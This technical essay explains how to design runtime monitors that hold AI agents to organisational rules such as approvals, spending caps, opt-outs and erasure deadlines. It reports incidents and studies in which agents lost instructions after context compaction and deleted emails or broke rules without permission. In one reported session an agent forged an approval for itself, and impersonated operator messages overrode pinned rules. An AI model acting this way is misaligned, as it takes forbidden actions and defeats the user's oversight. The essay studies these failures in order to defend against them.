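Galletta measured how much time monitoring added on a laptop, using a program that opened and closed a file 100,000 times. Without a monitor, each round took 1,318 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

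| Policy | Time added per round |
|---|---|
| 1 clause | 240 ns |
| 20 clauses | 295 ns |
| 1 history flag | 260 ns |
| 10 history flags | 432 ns |

Each extra flag adds about 19 nanoseconds, while finding the file's path takes about 169. So here, too, establishing what happened takes longer than remembering it, as Havelund and Roşu expected. On a web server under heavy load, a policy that combined two of the attack patterns reduced throughput by 5.5%, from 155,798 to 147,223 requests per second.

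In tests on seven attack patterns, BPFence stopped or reported every attack and left every harmless program alone. But Galletta used only one attack program and one harmless program per pattern, so the results are weak evidence about the false positive rate on ordinary workloads.

### Many rules in one monitor

An organisation may have dozens of rules, and many will share parts. If the office bans phoning contacts who have opted out, the new rule and R3 will both contain `once optout(c)`, and two separate monitors would each calculate and store it.

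Demir and Ulus's tool, LoomRV, combines all the formulas into one network in which each distinct subformula appears once. It evaluates subformulas before the formulas that contain them and gives a separate verdict for each rule. It keeps the current and previous values in two blocks of memory, like the rows `now` and `pre`, and swaps the blocks' roles after each step instead of copying the values.

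Demir and Ulus checked 30 rules on a trace of 1,000,000 steps, with the events in JSON, a common text format for logs:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| 30 separate Reelay monitors | 9.34 s |
| 30 separate LoomRV monitors | 4.42 s |
| One LoomRV monitor for all 30 rules | 0.80 s |

The combined monitor takes less than a millionth of a second per step to check all 30 rules. In this test, LoomRV took just as long to check a single formula joining the rules with "and", which shows only that some rule has been broken, as it did to give a separate verdict for each rule.

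Much of the gain comes from reading the trace once instead of 30 times. In another test, Demir and Ulus merged ten formulas that had little in common, which removed only 23% of the subformulas. The combined monitor was still 3.2 times as fast as ten separate LoomRV monitors on JSON input. With a compact binary format, which is much quicker to read, it was only 1.5 times as fast. A firm whose agent logs are in JSON would benefit from a combined monitor even if its rules had little in common.

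The formulas in these tests have a fixed set of yes-or-no inputs. The input `optout` can stand for Dana's opt-out or Ed's, but tracking both requires a separate input for each.

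## Limiting memory when rules refer to people, files and payments

A monitor for R3 needs a yes-or-no entry for every contact who has opted out, and the assistant keeps encountering new contacts. R3 is a first-order rule, meaning it contains a variable, like the c in "for every contact c", that can stand for any object. In *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties*, Havelund and Peled contrast these rules with propositional ones, which have a fixed list of yes-or-no inputs and take a fixed amount of memory to monitor. A first-order rule may involve more data values as the trace gets longer.

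### Growth that no monitor can avoid

A counting argument shows that some of this growth is unavoidable. Suppose the firm has 1,000 contacts, any of whom may have opted out, so there are 2^1000 possible sets of opted-out contacts. Any two of these sets differ by at least one contact, and a message to that contact breaks R3 under one set but not the other. To give the right verdict every time, the monitor therefore needs a different state for each set, which takes at least 1,000 bits with any data structure. Because the assistant may meet any number of contacts, the memory required has no upper limit.

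Bauer, Küster and Vegliach reach the same conclusion in *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013), using a formula that makes the monitor store each object of one kind until a particular event happens to it. R4 does the same with open erasure requests. They say a good monitor should not become less efficient as events accumulate, but show that for first-order rules this depends on the rule as well as the monitor. They leave open whether a program could identify the rules that force the monitor's memory to grow.

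### Growth that comes from the algorithm

Other monitors need more memory over time only because of how they work. Some rewrite the formula after each event to describe what must still happen. Suppose every payment must carry a reference number once the firm has closed its books for the year. A simple rewriting monitor adds another copy of this requirement at each event while the books are closed. After 10,000 such events it has 10,000 copies, although one would be enough.

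Bauer and colleagues tested a formula that causes this kind of duplication. The rewritten formula kept growing, while their own automaton-based monitor stayed about the same size. Both monitors grew on the formula that forces storage. The experiment used only five random traces of 100 events for each formula. It also measured one monitor by formula length and the other by number of states, so the trends are more informative than the sizes.

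*Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) describes a test of MonPoly, a monitoring tool developed at ETH Zurich. MonPoly stored every occurrence in a time window, rather than just the latest, and scaled badly as the window got longer, while the paper's own method took constant time. The test was designed to expose this weakness in MonPoly, which did much better on more typical rules.

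A developer can tell the two causes apart by looking for histories that the monitor stores differently but that could never require different verdicts. If there are many such histories, a better algorithm can save memory.

### Questions that no monitor can always answer

Some questions about first-order rules are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case, however much memory it has. In the logic that Bauer and colleagues use, a program can always work out whether the trace so far satisfies a rule. But they prove that no program can always tell whether every possible continuation will break the rule.

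The proof uses a word puzzle. The player receives several pairs of strings and has to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that joining the first strings gives the same text as joining the second strings. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but no program can determine for every such puzzle whether a solution exists. A rule could require the next event to contain a solution to one of these puzzles. If the puzzle has no solution, a violation is already certain, but a monitor can't always detect this. Bauer and colleagues' monitor never reports a false violation, but it may keep outputting "unknown" after a violation has become inevitable.

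Comparing numbers from different moments is enough to cause the same problem. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* using a two-counter machine, which can in principle carry out any computation. A rule such as "the next value is one more than this value" can describe the machine's steps, so deciding whether the rule can still be satisfied would mean predicting whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given point, which is impossible in general. The problem becomes solvable if the rule only compares numbers from the same moment.

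Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) identify further solvable cases in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties*. In their example, an agent shopping for a concert ticket must always keep the cheapest one it has seen. Suppose it must also end up with ticket 123, which costs €100. Once the agent bookmarks a ticket for €95, it can no longer satisfy both requirements, and the monitor can report this before the agent has finished shopping. Gianola and colleagues prove that their method always works if the data come from a read-only database without circular references and the rule compares numbers without doing arithmetic on them.

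The office's monitor avoids these problems because it judges each action by what has already happened. MonPoly and DejaVu, a tool described below, also give a verdict on each event. The disadvantage is that they report a violation only when it happens, even if it became inevitable much earlier.

### Splitting the trace by object

For R3, the monitor can send each event to a small monitor for the contact that the event mentions. Dana's monitor receives only events about Dana and needs one bit of memory. *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, notes that several tools use this approach, called trace slicing, and that it is very efficient but limits which rules a developer can express.

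Splitting lets several machines share the work, though it doesn't reduce the total number of records. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a case study with Google in which researchers split two years of logs, containing more than 26 billion events, and ran MonPoly on each part separately.

Splitting can give wrong verdicts if a rule connects different objects. R2 limits the firm's total spending, so a monitor that split the payments by supplier would allow $500 for each supplier. A rule that the assistant must answer customers in the order they wrote would need a separate monitor for every pair of customers, which is 499,500 monitors for 1,000 customers.

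Some events don't refer to any particular object but are still relevant to many. Under R4, for example, the nightly restart lets the monitor detect overdue requests, so it has to reach the small monitor of every person with an open request.

### Discarding records that no longer matter

A monitor can delete a record that can't affect any future verdict. *BDDs on the Run*, by Havelund and Peled, illustrates this with the rule that a program may write to a file only while the file is open. Once the program has closed a file, the monitor can treat it like one that was never opened, since writing to either would be a violation. If at most N files are open at once, the monitor needs space for only N files, even if the program opens millions over time.

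Havelund and Peled's method compares each stored value with the values that have not yet appeared in the trace. If nothing the monitor has stored distinguishes a value from these unseen ones, the monitor can delete it. In their example, the monitor has room for three files. The program opens and closes three files, reopens the first and then opens a fourth. The second and third files are still closed, so the monitor can reuse their space. This check can be slow, so they suggest running it periodically or when space is running out.

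Deleting records this way doesn't cause any errors, but how much memory it saves depends on the rule:

| Rule | When the monitor can delete a record |
|---|---|
| R1 | When the user revokes the approval |
| R2 | When the payment is 30 days old |
| R3 | Never |
| R4 | When the agent erases the person's data |

If the firm made each approval under R1 expire after one deletion, the monitor could then discard the approval. Under R3, the monitor could delete Dana's record only if the firm let her opt back in and she did.

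The firm could also add a time limit to a rule that doesn't have one. If approvals lapsed after 90 days, users would sometimes have to approve a deletion twice, and if opt-outs lapsed after two years, the assistant would start writing to people who had asked it to stop. Either limit changes the rule, so it should appear in the formula, where people can review it, not just in the monitor's storage settings.

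### Tables with ages: MonPoly

MonPoly uses the algorithm that Basin and colleagues published in 2008, which keeps a table for each temporal operator. For "A since B", each row contains the objects for which B was true and the time since then. At every event, the monitor updates the ages, deletes rows for which A is no longer true and adds a row with age 0 for any objects for which B is true now. It also deletes rows older than the operator's maximum age, if it has one.

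For R4, A is "the agent has not erased this person's data" and B is "this person requests erasure":

| Date | Event | Rows after the event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Dana requests erasure | Dana, 0 days |
| March 10 | Ed requests erasure | Dana, 9 days; Ed, 0 days |
| March 12 | Agent erases Ed's data | Dana, 11 days |
| April 1 | Firm restarts the agent | Dana, 31 days (violation) |

Once Dana's request is more than 30 days old, its exact age no longer matters, so the monitor can stop counting at 31 days.

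Basin and colleagues prove that the space this algorithm needs depends on how many different data values have appeared, not on how long the monitor has been running. The proof assumes a limit on how many consecutive events can have the same timestamp. If the assistant wrote to the same 200 customers for ten years, the tables would stop growing once all 200 had appeared. Rules about combinations of objects can still need a lot of memory. A table of which of 1,000 contacts may see which of 1,000 files could need a million rows.

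MonPoly's tables must be finite, which restricts the use of "not". The set of contacts who have not opted out, for example, includes every address the assistant has never seen. Before monitoring starts, MonPoly rejects any formula for which a table could become infinite. Writing R3 as a search for violations, `message(c) and once optout(c)`, avoids this problem because only finitely many contacts can match it.

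MonPoly can also add up amounts, as R2 requires. Basin and colleagues give a similar rule that limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. Their formula includes each withdrawal's position in the trace, because MonPoly treats a table as a set and would otherwise count two identical rows as one. Without positions, two $300 payments by the assistant would add up to $300, and MonPoly would miss the violation.

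### Decision diagrams: DejaVu

DejaVu numbers each data value when it first appears and writes the number in binary. It stores a set of values as a binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart. Each step branches on whether one bit is 0 or 1, and the end of the path shows whether the value belongs to the set. DejaVu merges identical parts of the diagram and leaves out steps that don't affect the result.

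With 20 bits, the diagram can represent about a million contacts. If the first 524,288 contacts to appear have all opted out and nobody else has, it only needs to test whether the leading bit is 0. An irregular set needs many more tests, so DejaVu can't avoid the growth that the counting argument requires. But its diagrams are often much smaller than a list.

DejaVu reserves one number for all the values it hasn't encountered. It can therefore represent "everyone who has not opted out" by swapping the yes and no answers, and it doesn't need MonPoly's restrictions on "not". Havelund and colleagues compared the two tools on three rules:

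| Rule | Events | MonPoly | DejaVu with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users must log in and open a file before accessing it | 1,100,006 | 58,455.8 s | 36.8 s |
| A file must be open before it is closed | 110,004 | 7,348.7 s | 6.3 s |
| Same rule about closing files | 1,100,004 | Unfinished after 16 hours | 30.3 s |
| Items must leave a queue in the order they entered | 5,051 | 158.3 s | 195.4 s |
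| Same rule about the queue | 10,101 | 1,140.0 s | Failed with an error |

DejaVu was far faster on the rules about files, but it had trouble with the queue rule, which compares pairs of items. With 40 bits instead of 20, it ran out of memory on the shorter queue trace. DejaVu's developers chose the tests and designed the traces to build up a lot of data, so the results don't show how large the difference would be in an ordinary office.

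DejaVu's approach suits R1 and R3, which depend only on whether certain events have happened and in what order. It suits R2 less well because the diagrams can't efficiently compare numbers. A later version of DejaVu can handle time limits, but it did not finish the timed benchmarks when Ulus compared it with Reelay. Reelay uses the same kind of diagram for data but handles time differently, and long time limits slowed it down much less.

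### Monitors with a bounded history

A monitor with fixed memory can't enforce every rule exactly. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that remember which accesses they have granted but not the order. Such a monitor can enforce a "Chinese Wall" policy, under which a consultant who has seen one bank's files may not open a competing bank's.

A similar monitor for the office could enforce R3, because R3 depends only on whether a contact has opted out. It couldn't enforce R1, because it would remember the same set of events for "approved, then revoked" and "approved, revoked, then approved again", and only the second history permits the deletion. Even for R3, the set of remembered events has a fixed maximum size only if the number of possible contacts is fixed.

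Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi (2008) studied which security policies a monitor can enforce when it can store only a limited amount of history. By the counting argument, no such monitor can enforce R3 with an unlimited number of contacts, however high the limit. The monitor can still be useful if its designer chooses which kind of error it makes.

### One million opt-outs in 1.2 megabytes

A Bloom filter stores a set in little memory but sometimes reports that an item is present when it isn't. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add Dana's address, the monitor runs it through several hash functions, which are fixed calculations that each turn the address into a position in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an address, the monitor runs the same calculations and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the monitor never added that address.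 If all are 1, the address is probably in the set, but other addresses may have set the same bits.

For a false positive rate of p, measured over addresses not in the set, the filter needs ln(1/p) / (ln 2)² bits per entry. At 1%, this is about 9.6 bits, so one million opt-outs take about 1.2 megabytes. The best number of hash functions at that rate is seven. A plain list with 25 bytes per address would take 25 megabytes. Most servers could easily store that list, so the filter is mainly useful where memory is scarce or where one machine runs many monitors.

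Under R3, the filter never misses an opt-out, but it blocks messages to about 1% of the contacts who haven't opted out. It blocks the same people every time, because their addresses always hash to the same bits. Out of 50,000 such contacts, about 500 would never hear from the assistant. The firm can prevent this by keeping the full list on disk and checking it whenever the filter reports a match. The verdicts are then exact, and about 99% of permitted messages need no disk lookup.

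Using the same filter for R1's approvals would be dangerous. If the agent tried to delete 1,000 files without approval, the filter would wrongly show about ten of them as approved, and the monitor would permit those deletions. The monitor also couldn't record a revocation by setting bits back to 0, because other approvals may depend on the same bits.

Because the filter's size is fixed, its false positive rate rises as more people opt out. Another million opt-outs would raise the rate from 1% to about 16% unless the firm enlarged the filter.

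### When the storage is full

When the monitor has deleted every record it safely can and still has no room for a new one, it can refuse an action, evict a record that still matters, or keep running and report "unknown" where information is missing. The best choice depends on the rule and on where the new record comes from.

For R2, the new record is a payment that the agent wants to make, so a monitor that can block actions should refuse the payment. Alternatively, the monitor can make room by merging two old payments into one record with the later date. The earlier payment then counts for longer than it should, which can cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation.

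For R1, the monitor can evict an old approval, though the user may then have to approve the deletion again. Evicting an opt-out or an erasure request is much worse because, like a reset, it can hide a violation. If the monitor evicted the least recently used request, as the in-kernel monitor BPFence does with deadlines, someone could send many requests to push out an earlier one.

The monitor can't refuse an opt-out or an erasure request, because these come from people outside the firm. For R3, it can set a single bit to record that its list is incomplete. It then reports a violation for messages to contacts on the list and "unknown" for messages to everyone else. To be sure of avoiding violations, the firm would have to hold the "unknown" messages until someone had checked the full log. That would stop most of the assistant's correspondence, so the firm should add storage or switch to a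 Bloom filter before the list fills up.

For R4, "unknown" is of little use if nobody knows whose request is missing. The monitor should immediately pass any request it can't store to a staff member, while it still has the person's name and 30 days remain to act.

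## Where the monitor's state is kept, whose it is and when it may be cleared

A monitor with plenty of storage can still lose its records if the firm keeps them in the wrong place. The firm can keep the records in the agent's context, in the agent's memory of stored notes, or in a separate store that only the monitor can change. The rules also need to be stored somewhere, because an agent can't deliberately follow R3 once R3 has dropped out of its context.

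| Place | What can alter it | After a compaction | After the nightly restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's context | The agent, and the software that summarises its history | Holds only what the summary includes | Empty |
| Agent's own memory | The agent | Unchanged, but the agent may not reread it | Unchanged, but the agent may not reread it |
| Separate store | The monitor | Unchanged | Unchanged |

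### An instruction lost in an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and told it to take no action until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

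Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, because one incident can't show that compaction was the cause. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the context into a summary once, when the context passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They did this 20 times, then continued from each summary with five differently worded prompts to keep going, for 100 sessions in total. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

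| Instruction in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 (37%) |

These percentages are rough, because the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, of which five kept the instruction.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more rules and models. Chen ran every combination of nine rules, seven models and seven conditions three times, for 1,323 episodes. Each episode begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A stretch of harmless work follows, and then a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so no one has to judge whether the agent meant to comply.

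No model broke the rule in the 189 sessions where it was still in the context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. With no rule at all, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so compaction undid much of the rule's effect.

For five of the models, Chen also checked whether the rule was still in the compacted text. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it was and in 38% of the 315 where it wasn't. Some of these sessions also contained hostile text, but three independent judge models recounted 81 sessions and got almost the same split, 0% and 40%.

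A further test shows that the missing rule caused the violations, rather than the length of the history. GLM-5.1 complied every time when it had the full 5,900-token history. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of sessions, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to 0%.

The office should expect its own results to be among the worse of these, because R1 to R4 are all specific to one organisation. A model could not learn from its training that Dana has opted out, for example. Compaction raised violations of organisation-specific rules by 50 percentage points. For a $100 limit on purchases, which resembles R2, the increase was 43 points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models tend to refuse such requests anyway.

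### Why a better summary is not enough

Some summaries preserve rules much better than others. In Chen's study, the rule survived in 88% of cases when the summariser could use 300 words and in 23% when it could use 15. Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of constraints survived in one group of agent histories when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. A firm could therefore lose fewer constraints by compacting early and allowing longer summaries.

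This would be hard to rely on over several months. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds, and the assistant's context may be compacted that often in a busy week. The choice of model doesn't guarantee compliance either. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in the main test, but it broke them in 70% of 20 sessions when Chen used the summariser from LangMem, a software library for agent memory.

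Summaries often drop a user's constraints even when the prompt explicitly asks for them. In their inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues used OpenClaw's summarising prompt, which has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, and 15 of the 20 summaries still dropped the instruction. They also placed 15 constraints, one at a time, in long conversations and tested several ways of shortening the conversations. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. No method kept more than 28.6% of another 126 constraints, which people had written in real software projects.

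A constraint's position also affects whether it survives summarising. With one summariser and one set of agent histories, 36% of constraints survived when they were in the first user message, 57% when they were in the middle and 80% when they were in the last. People usually state standing rules at the start. Software can protect those rules by always keeping the oldest messages, which brought violations down to 0% in Chen's test, but this wouldn't protect Dana's opt-out, which arrives in the middle of the assistant's work.

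### Copying the rules out and putting them back

Both studies tried storing rules separately and re-adding them to the context after each compaction, which Chen calls pinning. Pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and took about 47 tokens per rule. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the ordinary context.

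Pinning works only if somebody has already identified the rules. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small language model that reads each user message, extracts any lasting constraint and adds it to a list. The software then appends the list to every summary.

| Measure | Summary alone | Summary with extracted list |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints retained | 1.1–11.6% | 90.3–95.1% |
| Answers that complied | 53.7–54.4% | 93.4–96.3% |

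The ranges cover three kinds of conversation. The compliance test offered two responses, one of which broke the constraint, so 54% is close to chance.

The extractor would suit an instruction like Yue's, but it would miss Dana's opt-out, because it reads only what the user writes and Dana's request reaches the assistant as an email that a tool returns. Chen delivered the same rules through different channels and found that compaction raised violations by 33 points for rules in tool outputs, 45 for entries from the agent's memory and 50 for standing user instructions. Rules in the system message, which holds the operator's fixed instructions to the model, were unaffected because the software left that message out of the compaction. The firm can therefore put the text of R1 to R4 in the system message, but a list of several thousand opted-out contacts would take up too much of the context.

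An agent may break a rule even when it can see it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Chen found that a message that impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules raised violations from 0% to 17%. A label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine rule changes have to come through a channel outside the text the model reads.

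The assistant wrote the approval itself, which is a reason not to let the monitor for R1 look up approvals in the assistant's notes. A monitor with its own store would have flagged the deletions in all 43 sessions, because the user never approved any of them. Wang and colleagues' deletion tool ran without such a check.

The separate store works only if the firm controls what goes into it. The software that runs the tools should report payments and deletions, since the agent's description of its own actions may be wrong. Approvals should come from the user's side of the interface. The agent's process should not have permission to write to the store or change the rules.

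The agent may still read from the monitor's store. If it can check whether it may write to Dana, it can avoid a violation that the monitor would otherwise only report. Limiting each query to one contact and a yes-or-no answer also keeps the full list of opt-outs out of the agent's context. The store has to be on disk to survive the nightly restart, though a crash can still lose the most recent records.

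### Choosing the state key

The monitor files each piece of state under a state key. If the key is the session, the monitor can no longer find the record after the session ends, even if the record is still on disk. A better key is the variable that follows "for every" in the formula. R1 applies "for every item x", so the monitor files approvals by item. R2 has no such variable, so all payments belong in one list.

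| Rule | State key | Result of using the session or the agent as the key |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The item (an object) | An approval given to the main agent doesn't cover a deletion by its sub-agent |
| R2 | The organisation | Every session or agent gets its own $500 |
| R3 | The contact | A sub-agent can message someone who opted out in an earlier session |
| R4 | The person who made the request | Nobody follows up the request after the session in which it arrived |

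A monitor should key its state by session if the rule is about sessions, for instance if the assistant must read the firm's style guide at the start of each one. Similarly, a monitor that enforces a limit on failed logins should count them per account.

A key can also be too broad. If the monitor filed approvals by user, permission to delete one old invoice would cover every file that user owns. If R3 used the whole organisation as its key, one opt-out would stop all the firm's messages. A company that runs assistants for several firms has to add the firm to every key, or one firm's opt-outs will block another's mail. Ding and colleagues include this limit on scope, which they call "scope non-expansion", among the properties that an agent's stored state should preserve.

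The monitor's key should identify each file by the permanent number that the file system or document service assigns to it. Suppose the user approves the deletion of `draft.docx`, and a colleague then moves that file and saves a different one under the same name. A monitor that keys approvals by file name would let the agent delete the new file.

A contact may have several addresses. If Dana opts out from her work address and the assistant then writes to her private one, a monitor that records opt-outs by address will allow the message. To prevent this, the firm can give each person a contact ID and link all their known addresses to it. When staff discover that two contact records belong to the same person, the merged record should count as opted out if either one was, and should keep the date of the earliest open erasure request.

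### Sub-agents and shared accounts

A narrow key is especially risky with sub-agents, because the main agent can create as many as it needs. But if the sub-agents all share one list, the monitor can mishandle requests that arrive together. Suppose the assistant has spent nothing this month and two sub-agents each ask to pay $300 in the same second. If the monitor checks both requests against a total of $0 before recording either, it approves both. It has to check and record each payment in one indivisible step, so that it checks the second request against a total of $300.

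Security researchers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. Separation of duties is the principle that no one person should carry out all the steps of a sensitive process. Access-control systems commonly enforced it by checking which roles a person held or was using at the same time. *Multi-Session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* (Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, 2007) describes a bank teller who is promoted to auditor during the year. Because the teller never holds both roles at once, the system finds no conflict and lets the new auditor review cash they handled themselves months earlier.

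Their solution attaches the rule to a "business context" instead of a session. One context might be a single tax refund, in which a clerk prepares a cheque, two managers approve it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a different clerk issues it. A context can extend over many sessions, and one session can touch several contexts. For each action it permits, the system stores the user, role, operation, target, context and time. It checks later requests in the same context against these records, so a clerk who prepared a cheque cannot also issue it.

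This works only if the system can recognise the same user in every session. Chadwick and colleagues point out that some login systems issue a new identifier each time, and that a person with identities from two authorities could act as clerk under one and auditor under the other without being detected.

Sub-agents raise the same difficulty, since each may start with a fresh identifier. Suppose the office adds a rule that whoever prepares a payment may not approve it. The assistant could prepare the payment, then start a sub-agent to approve it under a different identifier. The monitor should therefore record which agent started each sub-agent, trace the chain back to the first agent, and treat that agent and all the sub-agents traced to it as one party.

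A monitor can't tell apart people who share an account. If two employees use the login `office`, the monitor will block a payment that one prepares and the other approves, although the firm's rule allows it. It also can't establish which of them approved a deletion under R1. Personal logins for approvals solve both problems, even if the staff still share a mailbox. Deciding whether sessions under unrelated accounts belong together is harder, because they may have no identifier in common.

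### Clearing state when an event ends it

Since the end of a session doesn't end an approval or a debt, the monitor needs another signal for deleting its records. It can follow this procedure:

1. When the monitor creates a record, it also stores what will end it: a revocation, a fulfilment or an expiry date.
2. When an ending event arrives, the monitor checks that it comes from a source entitled to send it and that it matches the record's key.
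3. The monitor checks whether any other rule still needs the record.
4. It deletes the record and any copies, and logs the date and the reason.
5. At a restart, a compaction or the end of a session, it saves its state and deletes nothing.
6. For a record that no event will end, it sets a review date, when a member of staff decides whether to keep it.

Under R1, the monitor has to process revocations promptly, because an approval that stays on file after the user revokes it permits a deletion that the user has forbidden. For R2, the monitor needs a clock that the agent can't set.

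Opt-outs under R3 get a review date unless the firm lets people opt back in. Even if it does, another rule may need the same record. For example, if the office also bans phone calls to people who have opted out, Dana might opt back in to emails but still not want calls. The monitor should then mark the record as ended for R3 and keep it for the other rule.

R4 needs the most careful check. The assistant's message that it erased Dana's data is weak evidence, because the data may be in several places. Ding and colleagues warn that a deletion request may reach only some of an agent's stored records and that deleted information can survive in material derived from it. The monitor can divide the request into parts, such as the customer list, the mail archive and the assistant's notes, and close the request only when the software for each part confirms the erasure. If the mail archive hasn't confirmed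 by day 30, the monitor reports a violation for that part.

Chadwick and colleagues clear their records in much the same way. A policy can name the last step of a business context, and when somebody completes that step, the system deletes the context's records from its working state but keeps the audit trail. If the policy names no last step, an administrator may have to remove the records. Chadwick and colleagues say that keeping records too long harms only performance, not security. That is true for their system because its records can only lead to refusals, but it isn't true for R1, where an old record can permit something.

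### What the law lets the firm keep

Data-protection law limits how much personal data the firm may hold and for how long. The UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports the UK regulator's observation that necessity is harder to establish when the scope of an agent's work is uncertain. It is easier to establish for a monitor, because the monitor's purpose is to check particular rules and the formulas show which data it needs. For R3, it needs an identifier and one yes-or-no entry, but not the email in which Dana explained why she was annoyed.

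In February 2026, Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, its recommendations for agent memory include dividing it by processing activity, case or user, separating the organisation's memory from users' memory, and setting strict retention periods. If the office divided memory only by user, it would break R3, because Dana may opt out with one employee's assistant and still get a message from another's. Her opt-out belongs in the organisation's part of the memory, and only the monitor should have access to it.

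R3 and R4 can also conflict. Suppose Dana opts out in March and asks for erasure in April, and the firm deletes everything about her, including the opt-out. In June a colleague imports an old customer list that contains her address. The assistant writes to her, and the monitor doesn't flag the message because the record of her opt-out is gone.

To prevent this, the monitor can replace her address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. It computes a code for each outgoing address in the same way and looks for a match. The list then has no readable addresses, but anyone with the key can still test whether Dana is on it. The firm should therefore treat the codes as personal data, take legal advice on keeping them, and tell Dana what it has kept.

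*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission).

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already in service when the duties start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An assistant that answers mail and orders supplies is probably not high-risk, but one that also screens job applicants could be.

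A duty to keep logs doesn't determine how long the monitor keeps its state. Under R2, a payment leaves the state after 30 days but might have to stay in the log for another five months. An opt-out under R3 can outlast a six-month log by years, so the firm can't rely on the log to rebuild the opt-out list. The state and the log therefore need separate retention periods and access rules. If the log refers to people by contact number and their names are in another table, the firm can delete Dana's name from that table without rewriting months of entries. The remaining entries may still identify her, depending on what else they contain.

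Zero-retention contracts impose a different limit. In these contracts, an AI supplier agrees not to store a customer's data after handling a request, though the exact terms decide which data and systems the promise covers. If the firm runs the monitor on its own computers, the supplier's promise doesn't stop the firm from keeping its four lists, but the firm can't count on the supplier to have a copy of an old conversation.

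If the supplier runs the monitor but isn't allowed to store anything, the monitor in effect resets after every request. The firm can avoid this by storing the state itself and sending the relevant part with each request. For a message to Dana, that part is a single entry. The monitor could sign the state digitally so it can detect any alteration when the state comes back. But a signature doesn't show whether a copy is the latest. An agent with access to the firm's copy could send back the validly signed version from before Dana opted out, and the supplier would have no newer version to compare it with. The firm therefore has to keep the state where the agent can't replace it.

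## What the monitor can conclude after a restart or missing events

A monitor that saves its state to disk can still lose part of it. A crash may destroy the latest records, and the monitor receives nothing while it is down. If it resumes without accounting for this gap, it treats unrecorded events as if they never happened. A sound monitor, one whose definite verdicts are always right, has to allow for everything that may have happened in the gap.

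### Keeping every possible state

After a restart or missing events, the monitor can keep a set of all the states it might be in and update each one when an event arrives. It reports a violation if the event breaks the rule in every possible state, no violation if it breaks the rule in none, and "unknown" if it breaks the rule in only some.

Suppose the monitor for R1 restarts with no records. A given file may or may not have an approval in force, so both states are possible:

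| Event after the restart | Possible states after the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the file | Approved, not approved | Unknown |
| User restores the file, revoking any approval | Not approved | No violation |
| Agent deletes the file again | Not approved | Violation |
| User restores the file and approves its deletion | Approved | No violation |

As after a reset, any new approval or revocation restores certainty about that file.

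Under R3, every message to Dana after the restart is "unknown" until the monitor receives an opt-out from her. If the agent writes to her after that, the monitor can report a violation. No event can establish that she has not opted out, unless the firm lets people opt back in.

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) presents a monitor for incomplete traces and proves that no other monitor can detect more violations without risking false alarms. The monitor stays silent only if the missing events could be filled in without breaking the rule, and in that case an alarm might be false.

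A gap doesn't always affect what the monitor can conclude. In one example, a Java program must not change a list while stepping through it. Suppose the program starts stepping through a list, two unidentified events follow, and the program then changes the list and fetches the next item. The last two events break the rule whatever the unidentified events were.

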